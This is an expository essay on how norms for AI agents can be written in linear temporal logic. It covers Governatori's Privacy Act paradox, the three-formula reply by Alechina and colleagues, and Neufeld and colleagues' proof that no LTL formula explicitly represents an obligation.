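# Encoding norms for AI agents as violation conditions, and why linear temporal logic cannot express obligations

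## Obligations, traces and linear temporal logic

A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits something, usually under a condition, such as the rule that drivers must stop when the light is red. Designers who want a software agent to follow norms often write them in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing sequences of events. Computer scientists first proposed LTL for specifying how programs should behave. An LTL formula is true of some sequences and false of the rest. A driver who runs a red light has broken the rule, but the rule is still in force, and a formula that is false of a sequence has no comparable status. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, distinguishes norms from other constraints by the fact that breaking a norm does not make the system that contains it inconsistent. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement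 Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, likewise describe norms as defining "ideal, not necessarily actual, behavior".

Take an AI agent that handles paperwork in an office. It must not send a customer record outside the company unless someone has authorised the transfer. If it does send a record without authorisation, it must notify the company's data officer before the end of the day. Four atomic statements (statements with no logical parts) cover everything that matters here:

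- s: the agent sends a customer record outside the company
- a: someone has authorised the transfer
- n: the agent notifies the data officer
- d: the working day ends

The second rule applies only after a breach of the first, so logicians call it a contrary-to-duty obligation. So a formal language for these two rules must be able to describe a breach without producing a contradiction.

### Obligation, prohibition and permission

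Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies obligation, permission and related notions. Its modern form goes back to papers that Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. Most systems add one symbol to ordinary propositional logic, the obligation operator O, where O(p) means "it is obligatory that p". Prohibition and permission then follow by definition. To forbid p is to oblige its opposite, O(¬p), with ¬ for "not". To permit p, in the simplest sense, is for no such prohibition to exist: ¬O(¬p). (Many papers write F for "forbidden", which invites confusion, because F means "eventually" in temporal logic.)

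Obligation and permission are therefore duals. P(p) is ¬O(¬p), where P means permission, and O(p) is equivalent to ¬P(¬p). Necessity and possibility are related in the same way, as are "all" and "some".

The system that most of the literature measures itself against is standard deontic logic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets it out, it consists of propositional logic plus two axioms and a rule:

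- **Axiom K:** O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory, so is its "then" part.
- **Axiom D:** O(p) → ¬O(¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden or, equivalently, whatever is obligatory is permitted.
- **Necessitation:** if p is a theorem of the logic, so is O(p).

Necessitation is mostly a convenience that keeps the system inside a well-studied family of modal logics, but it makes every logical truth obligatory. Together with K, it also leads to Ross's paradox. "The letter is sent" entails "the letter is sent or burned", so an obligation to send the letter yields an obligation to send it or burn it. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) makes O behave differently in its own system, partly to avoid this paradox.

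In the usual semantics, a rule can still hold in a world where it is violated, because what is obligatory in a world depends on what is true in the worlds acceptable relative to it. A world is acceptable relative to a possible world i if everything obligatory at i is true in it. O(p) is true at i exactly when p is true in all of these acceptable worlds, and p is permitted at i when it is true in at least one. Every world has at least one acceptable world. Axiom D depends on this, because if p and ¬p were both obligatory, both would have to be true in that acceptable world.

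However, world i need not be acceptable relative to itself. Suppose the agent sends the record in i but does not send it in any world acceptable relative to i. Then O(¬s) and s are both true at i, without contradiction. The principle "if O(p), then p" therefore fails, although its counterpart for necessity, "if necessarily p, then p", is a standard assumption. Alan Ross Anderson's 1950s definition of obligation, which uses only necessity and a statement that some norm has been violated, also allows obligations to be breached.

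Most norms are conditional and need a two-place operator, O(p|q), which means "p is obligatory when q holds". An unconditional obligation, O(p), is the special case in which q is trivially true. In many systems, q and O(p|q) together imply O(p), a step called factual detachment. The puzzles about contrary-to-duty obligations have convinced nearly everyone in the field that O(p|q) cannot be built from the one-place O and an ordinary "if … then".

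What counts as violating a conditional obligation is much less disputed. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, defines a state as violating O(p|q) if q is true there and p is not, and a sequence of states as violating O(p|q) if it contains at least one such state. The office agent's first rule is O(¬s|¬a), so a state violates it if s is true and a is false.

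### Kinds of permission, rule and deadline

The permission defined above, ¬O(¬p), is weak permission, which means only that there is no obligation to the contrary. Legal and everyday rules also contain strong permissions, which are explicitly granted and act as exceptions to an obligation or prohibition. In an example from Soldà and colleagues, an explicit permission to park guarantees that no prohibition on parking applies, whereas failing to find a prohibition is only a lack of evidence for one. In their restraining-bolt paper, Neufeld and colleagues admit only permissions that act as exceptions, and they note that the Sanskrit philosophical school of Mimamsa did the same.

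The word "unless" in the first office rule could express a strong permission. On that reading, the company forbids all sending outside, O(¬s), and then permits sending when a holds. Alternatively, the exception can be part of the prohibition's condition, which gives O(¬s|¬a). With a single exception, the same acts are breaches under both versions. With many exceptions, the second version becomes tedious to write because its author must list them all in advance. The agent cannot violate the permission in either version, so an agent that has authorisation and sends nothing has done nothing wrong.

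Obligations, prohibitions and permissions are regulative norms, which are rules about what to do. A normative system is a set of norms that apply together. It usually also contains constitutive norms, of the form "X counts as Y in context C", which turn plain facts into the facts that regulative norms refer to. In an example from *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), one rule requires every fence to be white and another classifies a red fence as not white. A state with the labels "fence" and "red fence" violates the first rule, but finding the violation takes both rules because neither label refers to white. In the office example, a constitutive norm might be that an email to an employee's private address counts as sending outside the company. Without it, an agent could forward records to such an address and no state would contain s.

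Norms also differ in how they relate to time. An agent must meet a punctual obligation immediately in any state where its condition holds. Once triggered, a maintenance obligation requires a condition to hold in every state until a deadline, while an achievement obligation requires the condition to hold at least once before the deadline. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) gives commercial examples of the last two. Customers must keep a positive balance for thirty days after opening an account, which is a maintenance obligation, and must pay within thirty days of receiving an invoice, which is an achievement obligation.

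A customer can break the duty about the balance on any of the thirty days, and the deadline only ends that duty, whereas the duty to pay is broken if the customer has not paid by the deadline. Achievement obligations also differ in whether they persist after the deadline. An unpaid invoice still has to be paid, but a baker who has missed the wedding need not deliver the cake. The office agent's duty to notify is an achievement obligation with trigger s ∧ ¬a (a record goes out and nobody has authorised it) and deadline d. It probably persists, like the duty to pay the invoice, since a data officer would presumably prefer a late notice to none, but missing the deadline is a breach whether or not the duty persists.

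The first office rule is punctual, but terms for kinds of obligation vary between papers. Governatori and colleagues treat prohibitions as a large class of maintenance obligations. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni call all the obligations in their paper "maintenance", although these are the same atemporal kind that the restraining-bolt paper later calls "punctual".

### The temporal operators

LTL has no acceptable worlds. Its formulas are true or false of a trace: one sequence of states, each described by the atomic statements true in it. In the original version, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, traces are infinite. The grammar is short. A formula is an atomic statement p, or has one of the forms ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ, X φ and φ U ψ, where φ and ψ are themselves formulas. Number the states of a trace from 0. Then, at position i:

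- p is true when p is among the atomic statements of state i;
- ¬φ is true when φ is not, and φ ∧ ψ is true when both φ and ψ are;
- X φ ("next φ") is true when φ is true at position i + 1;
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true when ψ is true at some position j, with j ≥ i, and φ is true at every position from i up to, but not including, j.

A formula is true of the whole trace when it is true at position 0. F φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates true U φ, G φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, and φ R ψ ("φ releases ψ") abbreviates ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ). φ R ψ is true when either ψ holds forever or ψ holds up to and including a moment at which φ is true.

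Suppose the agent sends a record without authorisation in the morning and tells the data officer in the afternoon, after which the day ends and nothing further happens:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | none | s | none | n | d | none |

X s is true at position 0 because s is true at position 1, and F n is true at position 0 because n is true at position 3. G ¬s is false at position 0 but true at position 2, since the agent sends nothing from then on. So a formula's truth value can change along a single trace.

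The deadline is met at position 1, where the record goes out, if n R ¬d is true there, meaning that the day stays unfinished until the notice has been given. By definition, n R ¬d is the negation of ¬n U d, which is true at position 1 only if d occurs with no notice at any earlier position from 1 onwards. The only d is at position 4, and there is a notice at position 3, so ¬n U d is false and n R ¬d is true.

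Suppose the notice moves to position 4, so that n and d are true together. Since n is false at positions 1 to 3 and d is true at 4, ¬n U d is true and the release formula is false. This fits the word "before" in the rule, since a notice given in the state where the day ends is too late. If both n and d are removed from the trace, the release formula is true again because there is no deadline to miss. The similar-looking ¬d U n is false in that case because it requires a notice at some point, even if the deadline never arrives.

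An office day has an end, and so do most tasks that designers give to agents. LTLf, the version of LTL for finite traces, keeps the grammar of LTL and changes the truth conditions only where the trace ends. The standard reference, De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, defines X φ as false at the final position whatever φ is, because there is no next state. A formula can therefore identify the final state as the one where X true is false. Some papers use a weak "next", which is always true at the final position. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues, 2026) uses X for the weak "next" and X[!] for the strong one, so it is worth checking the convention before copying a formula from one paper to another.

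Some familiar formulas change their meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F d means that the day ends infinitely often, and F G d means that d is true in every state from some point on. On a finite trace, both mean only that d holds in the last state. Both are false of the trace in the table, but they become true if that trace is cut after position 4, because d holds there.

The "obligation properties" that De Giacomo and colleagues study are Boolean combinations of "always" and "at least once" requirements on the beginnings of a trace. This class belongs to a hierarchy of temporal formulas that goes back to Manna and Pnueli's *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (1990) and, despite its name, has nothing to do with duties.

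The semantics give some reason to doubt that temporal logic already contains a deontic operator under another name, even though F and G are duals, just as permission and obligation are. Whether O(¬s) is true at a world depends on what happens in other worlds, the acceptable ones, whereas the truth of G ¬s on a trace depends on that trace alone. De Giacomo and Vardi encounter the same limit in a setting without norms. They can write an LTLf formula for "if the agent performs this action, its precondition held", but not for "if the precondition holds, the action is possible", because such formulas describe what happens on a run and not what could have happened instead.

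### From agents to traces

In research on norm-following agents, traces mostly come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. The environment is a labelled Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each next state, a reward function, and a labelling function that lists the atomic statements true in each state. The agent chooses actions according to a policy, which assigns to each state either one action or, as in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026), a probability for each action.

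When the agent follows a policy, it passes through a sequence of states, and the labels of those states form a trace. The labels describe the office agent's situation, so they leave out s and n, which are actions. The restraining-bolt paper by Neufeld and colleagues deals with this by adding the agent's action to the labels at each step, so that a single entry in the trace can record both that nobody has authorised the transfer and that the agent is sending the record.

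## Reading "obligatory" as "always": the Privacy Act example and the reply to it

The most direct way to write a norm in LTL is to put G, "always", where deontic logic has O. A flat ban on sending records then becomes G ¬s. This approach is attractive partly because model checkers, programs that test whether every run of a system satisfies a temporal formula, already work on industrial systems. Governatori objected that researchers had neglected whether such translations make sense for norms. He tests the translation on an invented statute in a paper he first circulated in 2014 and published in the proceedings of a 2015 conference on artificial intelligence and law.

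### The Privacy Act

The statute is fictional, but Governatori modelled the logical structure of its sections on clauses in Australian privacy law. It has three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information, unless a court order authorises the collection.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information, unless they have permission to collect personal information.

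Personal information and medical information do not overlap under the Act. Four atomic statements are enough to describe a case:

- A: the entity collects personal information
- B: the entity destroys the personal information before accessing it
- C: a court order authorises the collection of personal information
- D: the entity collects medical information

Much like the office agent's two rules, sections 1 and 2 contain a prohibition, an exception and something to do after a breach. But here the later act makes up for the breach, so an entity that breaks section 1 and then destroys the information is back in a legal position, though a less good one than if it had never collected anything. Governatori calls this kind of duty a compensatory obligation and distinguishes it from the usual template for contrary-to-duty obligations, in which O(α) is paired with "if ¬α, then O(β)". A compensatory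 obligation comes into force only when there has been a violation, whereas the template would oblige an entity to destroy personal information merely because it had collected it, even if a court had ordered the collection.

Section 3 has no counterpart in the office. Its exception depends on whether somebody has a permission, not on a plain fact such as whether a court order exists.

Suppose that an entity without a court order collects personal and medical information, notices that it had no right to the personal information, and destroys it unread. Section 2 excuses the collection of the personal information but does not make it permitted, because a permitted collection would need no excuse. So the entity never had permission to collect personal information, the exception in section 3 does not apply, and the collection of medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about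 a dozen legal professionals, including corporate counsel, high court judges and law professors, and all of them agreed. He calls this a "pseudo empirical validation", which is fair, but it is hard to read the Act any other way.

His classification of the possible situations comes to this:

| Situation | Status under the Act |
|---|---|
| C | compliant |
| ¬C, A, B | weakly compliant: a breach of section 1 with compensation |
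| ¬C, A, ¬B | not compliant: a breach of section 1 without compensation |
| ¬C, D | not compliant: a breach of section 3 |
| ¬C, ¬A, ¬D | compliant |

A situation that fits two rows gets both verdicts. The entity in the example fits the second row and the fourth, so it has made amends for one breach and is guilty of another. If C is false and D is true, the situation is not compliant, whatever else happens.

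### G for prohibitions, F for permissions

Governatori treats prohibitions as maintenance obligations, and this makes G the obvious translation. The translation of permission then follows without any further choice. Weak permission is ¬O(¬p), and ¬G ¬p is F p. Even axiom D seems to survive, since G p → F p is true on every trace. A first version of the Act in LTL is therefore:

- G ¬A, together with (G ¬A ∧ A) → G B
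- C → F A
- G ¬D
- F A → F D

These formulas contradict each other when there is a court order. If C is true, the second line yields F A, which contradicts G ¬A, and the fourth line then yields F D, which contradicts G ¬D. The contradictions arise because legal rules are defeasible, meaning that an exception or a stronger rule can block them, while an LTL formula in a list of requirements holds without exception. Governatori can remove these contradictions by moving each exception into the condition of the rule it overrides, so that G ¬A becomes ¬C → G ¬A, and G ¬D becomes G ¬A → G ¬D.

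The formula for section 2 has a worse defect. Its antecedent, G ¬A ∧ A, should describe a breach of section 1 ("A is forbidden, and A happens"), but it is a contradiction because G covers the present moment as well as the future. The conditional is therefore vacuously true of every trace and never obliges anyone to destroy anything. The principle "if G p, then p" holds at every position of every trace, whereas "if O(p), then p" fails in deontic logic.

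Permission has the same problem. C → F A was meant to express that a court order permits the collection of personal information, but it is true only if an entity with a court order later collects some. If an entity obtains an order and then collects nothing, the formula is false, although the entity has done nothing wrong. Similarly, F A → F D turns "whoever may collect personal information may also collect medical information" into a prediction that whoever collects personal information will also collect medical information.

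F also has two conflicting uses. It is the natural translation of an achievement obligation, such as the duty to pay an invoice, but it already stands for permission. F A would have to mean both that the entity may collect personal information and that it must do so at some point. Destroying the information is something one does once, so the G B in the first line is wrong, but F B would look like a mere permission to destroy it. Using F for obligation instead does not help, because its dual G then becomes permission and axiom D becomes F p → G p, which means that whatever happens once happens always.

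Governatori accepts that F is a poor choice for permission and expects odd results from it. He argues that F follows if permission is the lack of a contrary obligation and prohibitions are maintenance obligations, and that without F, LTL has no permissions. This defence is less persuasive than it sounds, because the lack of a contrary obligation is only weak permission, and he says the permissions in the Act are strong. Once he has written the exceptions into the conditions of the prohibitions, C → F A is unnecessary, because the prohibition in section 1 does not apply when C is true.

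### The compensation operator and the paradox

To express section 2 properly, Governatori adapts an idea from his earlier work with Antonino Rotolo on a logic of violations, in which a special operator, ⊗, links an obligation to the one that compensates for breaking it. In his LTL version, φ ⊗ ψ is true at position i of a trace when one of two conditions is met:

- φ is true at every position from i onwards; or
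- there are positions j and k, with i ≤ j ≤ k, such that φ is false at j and ψ is true at k.

So ¬A ⊗ B is true if the entity never collects personal information, or if it does and destroys the information at that moment or later. The operator is new only as notation, since φ ⊗ ψ is equivalent to G φ ∨ F(¬φ ∧ F ψ). (Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Time and Compensation Mechanisms in Checking Legal Compliance*, later added time to the original logic of violations itself, so that it can handle chains of reparative obligations with different temporal constraints.)

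With ⊗ in place and the exceptions moved, the Act becomes four formulas:

- **N1:** ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
- **N2:** C → F A
- **N3:** G ¬A → G ¬D
- **N4:** F A → F D

Governatori counts a course of action as compliant if all four are true at every one of its states. The entity that collected both kinds of information and destroyed the personal information produces this trace, in which there is never a court order:

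| State | t0 | t1 | t2 | t3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | none | A, D | B | none |

N1 is true at t0 and t1 because the collection at t1 is followed by destruction at t2, and true from t2 onwards because the entity collects no more personal information. N2 is true throughout because C is false throughout. N3 is true at t0 and t1 because its "if" part, G ¬A, is false, and true from t2 onwards because both its parts are true. N4 is true at t0 and t1 because F A and F D are both true, and true afterwards because F A is false.

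All four formulas are therefore true at every state, so the entity counts as compliant. Yet at t1 it collected medical information without a court order, which is illegal under the Act. Governatori presents this mismatch as a new deontic paradox.

The problem is in N3, which was supposed to express that if the collection of personal information is forbidden, then so is the collection of medical information. But the truth of G ¬A depends on whether anyone collects personal information, not on whether anyone may. When the entity breaks section 1, it makes G ¬A false, which lifts the restriction on medical information just as permission to collect personal information would.

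Governatori's diagnosis is more general. A compensated violation leaves the entity in a state that is still legal in some sense, so the violation is permitted in any logic where an act is permitted if it is true in at least one legal state. He adds, without working it out, that the paradox is easy to reproduce in standard deontic logic, and he conjectures that it also arises in other logics with this kind of permission. The trace is therefore poor evidence that an obligation operator would have done better than LTL, because an operator with this definition of permission would have failed on the same case.

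N4 produces a further error. If D is removed from t1, the entity collects personal information illegally, destroys it, and does not collect medical information. This is the weakly compliant case in the second row of Governatori's table. But F A is now true at t0 and t1 while F D is false, so N4 is false and the formulas classify the trace as non-compliant. They therefore reject an entity that made amends for its only breach, even though they accept one that also committed a second, uncompensated breach. Governatori remarks in a footnote that N3 and N4 together make F A and F D equivalent, and he calls this side effect harmless for his purpose. He is right, since one wrong verdict is enough to exhibit a paradox, but the side effect shows that N1 to N4 are a weak basis for judging LTL as a whole.

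### The same example in compliance software

Many companies describe their work as business processes, which are ordered sets of tasks, and use software to check those processes against regulations. In *No Time for Compliance*, Governatori and Hashmi (2015) applied the objection to the temporal-logic frameworks behind such software. They gave an example in which LTL produces a result incompatible with the legal understanding of the norms.

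*Evaluating Business Process Compliance Management Frameworks* (Hashmi 2015), a doctoral thesis that Governatori supervised, treats the problem in detail. It criticizes COMPAS, a framework in which users choose ready-made patterns that stand for LTL formulas. The pattern for a prohibition is "isAbsent", which translates as G ¬A. Combining a prohibition with COMPAS's "Else" pattern for compensation yields a formula that is always false, because it conjoins G ¬A with a later A. Designers of working software had thus run into much the same contradiction as in Governatori's first translation. Hashmi replaces the "Else" pattern with a version of ⊗.

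COMPAS has no pattern for permissions. Nobody can violate a permission, but Hashmi replies that a permission can still determine which prohibitions are in force. For example, a firm might look for a court order, find one, and collect personal and then medical information. This is lawful, but the firm's process fails the compliance check if the software contains "D isAbsent" and nothing about permission.

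Hashmi therefore uses F A for permission once more and reduces the Act to two formulas:

- **LTL1:** G(C ∨ (G ¬A ∨ F(A ∧ F B)))
- **LTL2:** G(F A ∨ G ¬D)

The business process consists of three tasks: collect personal information, collect medical information, destroy the personal information. In this model the statements stay true once a task has made them true, so the labels accumulate as the process runs:

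| State | start | after task 1 | after task 2 | after task 3 | end, repeated forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | none | A | A, D | A, B, D | A, B, D |

C is false in every state. From every state, A is true then or later, and B is true in a state after that, so LTL1 is true. F A is also true in every state, so LTL2 is true. The process passes even though D becomes true without a court order.

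This version improves on N1 to N4 by dropping N2 and N4, which had the absurd results that a court order forces an entity to collect information and that collecting one kind forces it to collect the other. LTL2 is N3 in another form (F A ∨ G ¬D is equivalent to G ¬A → G ¬D), required at every state, and that is enough by itself to allow the illegal act. LTL2 also classifies some lawful collections as breaches. Suppose an entity has a court order and collects only medical information. The order permits it to collect personal information, so section 3 allows what it did, and the case falls in the first row of Governatori's table. But F A is false because the entity never collects personal information, and G ¬D is false because it collects medical information, so LTL2 is violated.

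Replacing F A with C removes both errors. The resulting formula, G(C ∨ ¬D), is true if the entity never collects medical information at a moment without a court order. Under the Act, an entity has permission to collect personal information exactly when there is a court order, so the new formula still classifies traces correctly. However, it no longer represents section 3's reference to a permission.

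### Three formulas for three kinds of run

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, take this route for the whole Act. They were responding to the fact that researchers had begun to cite Governatori's paper as an argument against specifying norms in temporal logic at all. In their view the paper shows only that one cannot translate "obligatory" as "always true" and "permitted" as "eventually true", which is what anyone should have expected. They do not try to translate the deontic words. They take Governatori's classification of situations and write one formula for each kind of run (their word for a trace of a system):

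- **Fully compliant:** G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D)). At every moment there is a court order, or the entity collects neither kind of information.
- **Weakly compliant:** F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D). The entity collects personal information illegally at least once, destroys it at that moment or later every time, and never collects medical information without a court order.
- **Violating:** F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B))). At some moment without a court order, the entity collects medical information, or collects personal information that it never goes on to destroy.

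They state that the three formulas partition all possible runs, so that each run satisfies exactly one. This is easy to check. A run fails to satisfy the third formula when, at every moment without a court order, D is false and any occurrence of A has a B at that moment or later. In symbols this is G(¬C → ¬D) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B), which is the second formula without its first part, F(¬C ∧ A). The non-violating runs that satisfy F(¬C ∧ A) are therefore weakly compliant. In the other non-violating runs, A never occurs without C, so the requirement about B never applies. D never occurs without C either, and these two conditions together are equivalent to the first formula.

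Governatori's trace has D true and C false at t1, so the third formula is true. The first is false because the entity collects information at t1 without an order. The second is false because its last part is false, although its first two parts are true. The trace is therefore violating, which agrees with the dozen lawyers' judgment. The formulas also give the expected result for Hashmi's process and for every row of the table. The entity that collected only personal information and destroyed it is weakly compliant, and an entity with a court order may collect either kind of information, both or neither.

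The new formulas also handle court orders that arrive late. Suppose an entity has no order on Monday and collects nothing, then receives an order on Tuesday, collects personal information and keeps it. The first of the three formulas is true, provided the entity collects nothing further without an order. N1 is false on Monday because C is false then and ¬A ⊗ B is false too, since the information collected on Tuesday is never destroyed. In Governatori's formula, what matters is whether there is an order at one moment, and the restriction on collection covers all the time from then on, whereas in Alechina and colleagues' formula, what matters is whether there is an order at the moment of each collection.

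They acknowledge two simplifications, both inherited from Governatori. The first is that B describes a single state, while "destroys the information before accessing it" concerns a stretch of time. ¬Read U Destroyed, meaning that the entity does not read the information until it has destroyed it, would capture this better. The second is that F B sets no time limit. An entity that keeps promising to destroy the information tomorrow has not yet falsified F B on any day, whereas a real statute would presumably contain a deadline.

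### Who works out which norms hold

The two sides hardly disagree about whether LTL can separate the lawful traces from the unlawful ones. Governatori had already granted that his paradox concerns one formalisation and does not show that LTL itself cannot represent the scenario. He wrote that one could list all the paths of a system that break no norm and construct formulas from the list, but he called this exercise "useless" for two reasons.

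One objection is that if the formulas come from the lawful paths of a system, testing the system against them always gives a positive answer, which Governatori calls "totally uninformative". This would be a serious defect, but Alechina and colleagues wrote their formulas from a classification with five rows, not from an inventory of one system's paths. Anyone can evaluate the formulas on the traces of a new system, and the answer can be negative, as it is for Governatori's own trace.

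His other reason is that people must work out which norms hold, and when, before they can say which paths violate them, and this one does apply. Alechina and colleagues begin from Governatori's table, which he arrived at by legal reasoning. With no court order there is no permission to collect personal information, and without that permission there is none to collect medical information. Their formulas contain only the conclusion of this reasoning, with C where section 3 has "permission to collect personal information".

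The work takes a minute or two with three sections, but it is more of a burden when the rules change. Suppose the legislature adds a fourth section under which anyone may collect personal information with the written consent of the person concerned, and let E stand for such consent. Because of the unchanged section 3, consent now also permits the collection of medical information. In a language with a permission operator, the drafter adds one rule, from E to permission for A, and permission for D follows from the existing rule that links it to permission for A. In LTL, somebody has to notice this consequence and replace C with C ∨ E throughout the three formulas, including in the parts that concern only medical information.

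An expert who understands the regulations could in principle record by hand which obligations are in force in each state of a business process, and the software would then need no logical representation of the rules. But Hashmi reports that for a real, medium-sized process with about 40 tasks, this would have required entries for more than 25,000 states and over 100 obligations. That is up to two and a half million separate judgements. Writing formulas in the manner of Alechina and colleagues takes less work, because a single G(C ∨ ¬D) covers every state at once. The effort instead grows with the number of rules and the interactions between them, and the Privacy Act example, with only one such interaction, gives little indication of how fast.

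In a survey article for the *Journal of Applied Logics* special issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), the same three researchers repeated their reply almost word for word and left the objection about human reasoning unanswered. They did add that a weakly compliant run corresponds to a "small violation", which would deserve a small sanction. The third formula, for violating runs, misses these small violations because it is true only of runs on which something remains unexcused once section 2 has had its effect. A violation formula for section 1, meaning a formula true of exactly the traces on which someone breaks that section, would be F(¬C ∧ A), which is true of weakly compliant runs too. A designer who wants to penalise every illegal collection, but penalise it less if the entity destroys the information, needs both formulas.

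In the abstract of a talk from 2017 or later, Governatori again argued that temporal logic either fails to capture some aspects of normative reasoning or produces outcomes that conflict with the legally expected ones. The three formulas of 2016 avoid that conflict for the Privacy Act, since their outcomes match the legal ones on every row of his table. The objection about normative reasoning remains, because no step in those formulas leads from one permission to another.

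Neufeld and colleagues, in their paper on safe reinforcement learning, attribute much of the disagreement to two meanings of "representing norms". Governatori was looking for an explicit representation, a formula that itself expresses that something is obligatory, and Neufeld and colleagues prove that LTL has none. Alechina and colleagues offer an implicit representation, which only separates the traces that violate a norm from those that do not. Neufeld and colleagues also give an algorithm that derives implicit representations from a set of rules, so that a theorem prover does part of the reasoning that Governatori thought people would have to do. These rules are written in a deontic logic, which has an obligation operator.

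## The proof that no LTL formula behaves as an obligation

Neufeld and colleagues distinguished explicit from implicit representations in 2022, while trying to make learning agents follow norms with tools that others had built for safety requirements in LTL. An explicit representation of O(p|q) would be an LTL formula, built from p and q, that means "p is obligatory when q holds", whereas an implicit one only separates traces that break the norm from those that do not. Neufeld repeats and expands the 2022 argument in a 2023 dissertation, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. There Neufeld credits Governatori and Hashmi with the conjecture that no explicit representation exists, but finds no definitive argument for it in their papers, and the theorem is meant to supply one.

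Scheutz and Little use these words differently in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*. They call an approach explicit if the agent has its norms in a formal language, and implicit if it learns good behaviour only from rewards or demonstrations. An LTL formula is explicit in that sense. But they also use "explicitly" in Neufeld and colleagues' sense when they write that their earlier LTL methods "did not explicitly represent obligations and prohibitions".

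### Theorem 1

The proof starts from the earlier definition of violation, under which a trace violates O(p|q) if it contains a state where q is true and p is not. A trace complies with any norm it does not violate. The negation ¬O(p|q) means that p is not obligatory when q holds, so it permits ¬p. Since nobody can violate a permission, every trace complies with ¬O(p|q).

Suppose that someone claims to have found an explicit representation in LTL. Call the formula Ob(p, q), to keep it apart from the deontic O(p|q). The claim has two clauses:

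- **Representation:** Ob(p, q) directly represents "p is obligatory when q holds".
- **Compliance:** a trace satisfies Ob(p, q) exactly when it complies with O(p|q).

Theorem 1 states that the claim is false, provided that at least one trace complies with at least one obligation. The proof is short:

1. Take a trace that complies with O(p|q). By the compliance clause, Ob(p, q) is true of it.
2. Since Ob(p, q) represents "p is obligatory when q holds", its negation, ¬Ob(p, q), must represent "p is not obligatory when q holds".
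3. Nothing can violate that negation, so the trace complies with it as well.
4. Hence ¬Ob(p, q) is also true of the trace, which is a contradiction.

In the office example, the trace could be a day on which the agent sends nothing. That day complies with the ban on unauthorised sending, and it would also comply with a company policy without the ban. If truth and compliance were the same thing, the ban would both exist and not exist.

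### Testing the premises

The proof assumes that some trace complies with some obligation. Neufeld and colleagues call this assumption sensible and don't prove it, but it always holds. No state can violate O(p|p), because p would have to be both true and false there, so every trace complies with it.

Step 4 is more doubtful because the compliance clause, as written, covers only O(p|q). Getting from "the trace complies with ¬O(p|q)" to "¬Ob(p, q) is true of the trace" requires truth and compliance to coincide for negated obligations too. The paper does not list this as an assumption. It is presumably part of what "directly represents" means, since the dissertation adds that a formula representing an obligation should share the characteristics of obligations.

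Limiting the compliance clause to obligations avoids the contradiction. G(q → p) satisfies the clause because it is true of exactly the traces that comply with O(p|q). But its negation, F(q ∧ ¬p), means that at some point q held and p did not, so the rule was broken. The negation of an obligation should mean that there is no such rule. For example, a company's policy against leaking customer records still exists after an agent violates it.

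F(q ∧ ¬p) does not express the opposite rule either. In *Directives and Norms*, Ross (1968) distinguishes the external negation of a norm, which removes the duty, from its internal negation, which requires the opposite. The two are equivalent for ordinary statements of fact but not for norms. With an obligation operator, they are written ¬O(p|q) and O(¬p|q). F(q ∧ ¬p) is neither of these, since it states that somebody broke the rule.

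Reading G(q → p) as an obligation also gives wrong results when no norm is violated. On a day when the agent sends no records and gives no notices, G(¬a → ¬s) and G(¬a → ¬n) are both true. On this reading, the second formula means that the company has forbidden the agent to notify the data officer without an authorisation, which it never did.

So the narrower clause saves the formula from contradiction but does not make it an obligation. A shorter argument reaches the theorem's conclusion without involving compliance with permissions. If Ob(p, q) represents an obligation, it should be true whenever that obligation is in force. On a trace where the obligation is in force and somebody breaks it, the formula must be true because the obligation is in force, and false because the trace does not comply. This argument needs a broken rule instead of the kept rule in the original proof, and Governatori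 started from the premise that people can break norms.

It is odd to speak of "complying" with a permission, but the original proof's contradiction also arises if we suppose instead that no trace complies with a permission, on the grounds that a permission demands nothing. If truth and compliance still coincide, ¬Ob(p, q) is false of every trace, so Ob(p, q) is true of every trace. Every trace then complies with O(p|q), including those that violate it. The only consistent option is that a trace complies with ¬O(p|q) exactly when it violates O(p|q). Only agents that send records without authorisation would then comply with a permission to do so. Governatori's F A had this defect, since it classified as non-compliant the entity that obtained a court order and never used it.

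### How little depends on LTL

The proof relies only on the fact that exactly one of φ and ¬φ is true of any given trace, and not on how LTL treats time. Propositional logic and branching-time temporal logics have the same property.

Standard deontic logic also has ordinary negation, and its obligation operator fails the same test. At a world where the agent breaks the rule against sending, O(¬s) and s are both true, but the compliance clause does not allow an obligation formula to be true where the obligation is violated. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer deontic logic to LTL. It shows that in any language with ordinary negation, a formula that is true exactly when the agent complies cannot have a negation that expresses the absence of the duty, so one of the two clauses must be dropped.

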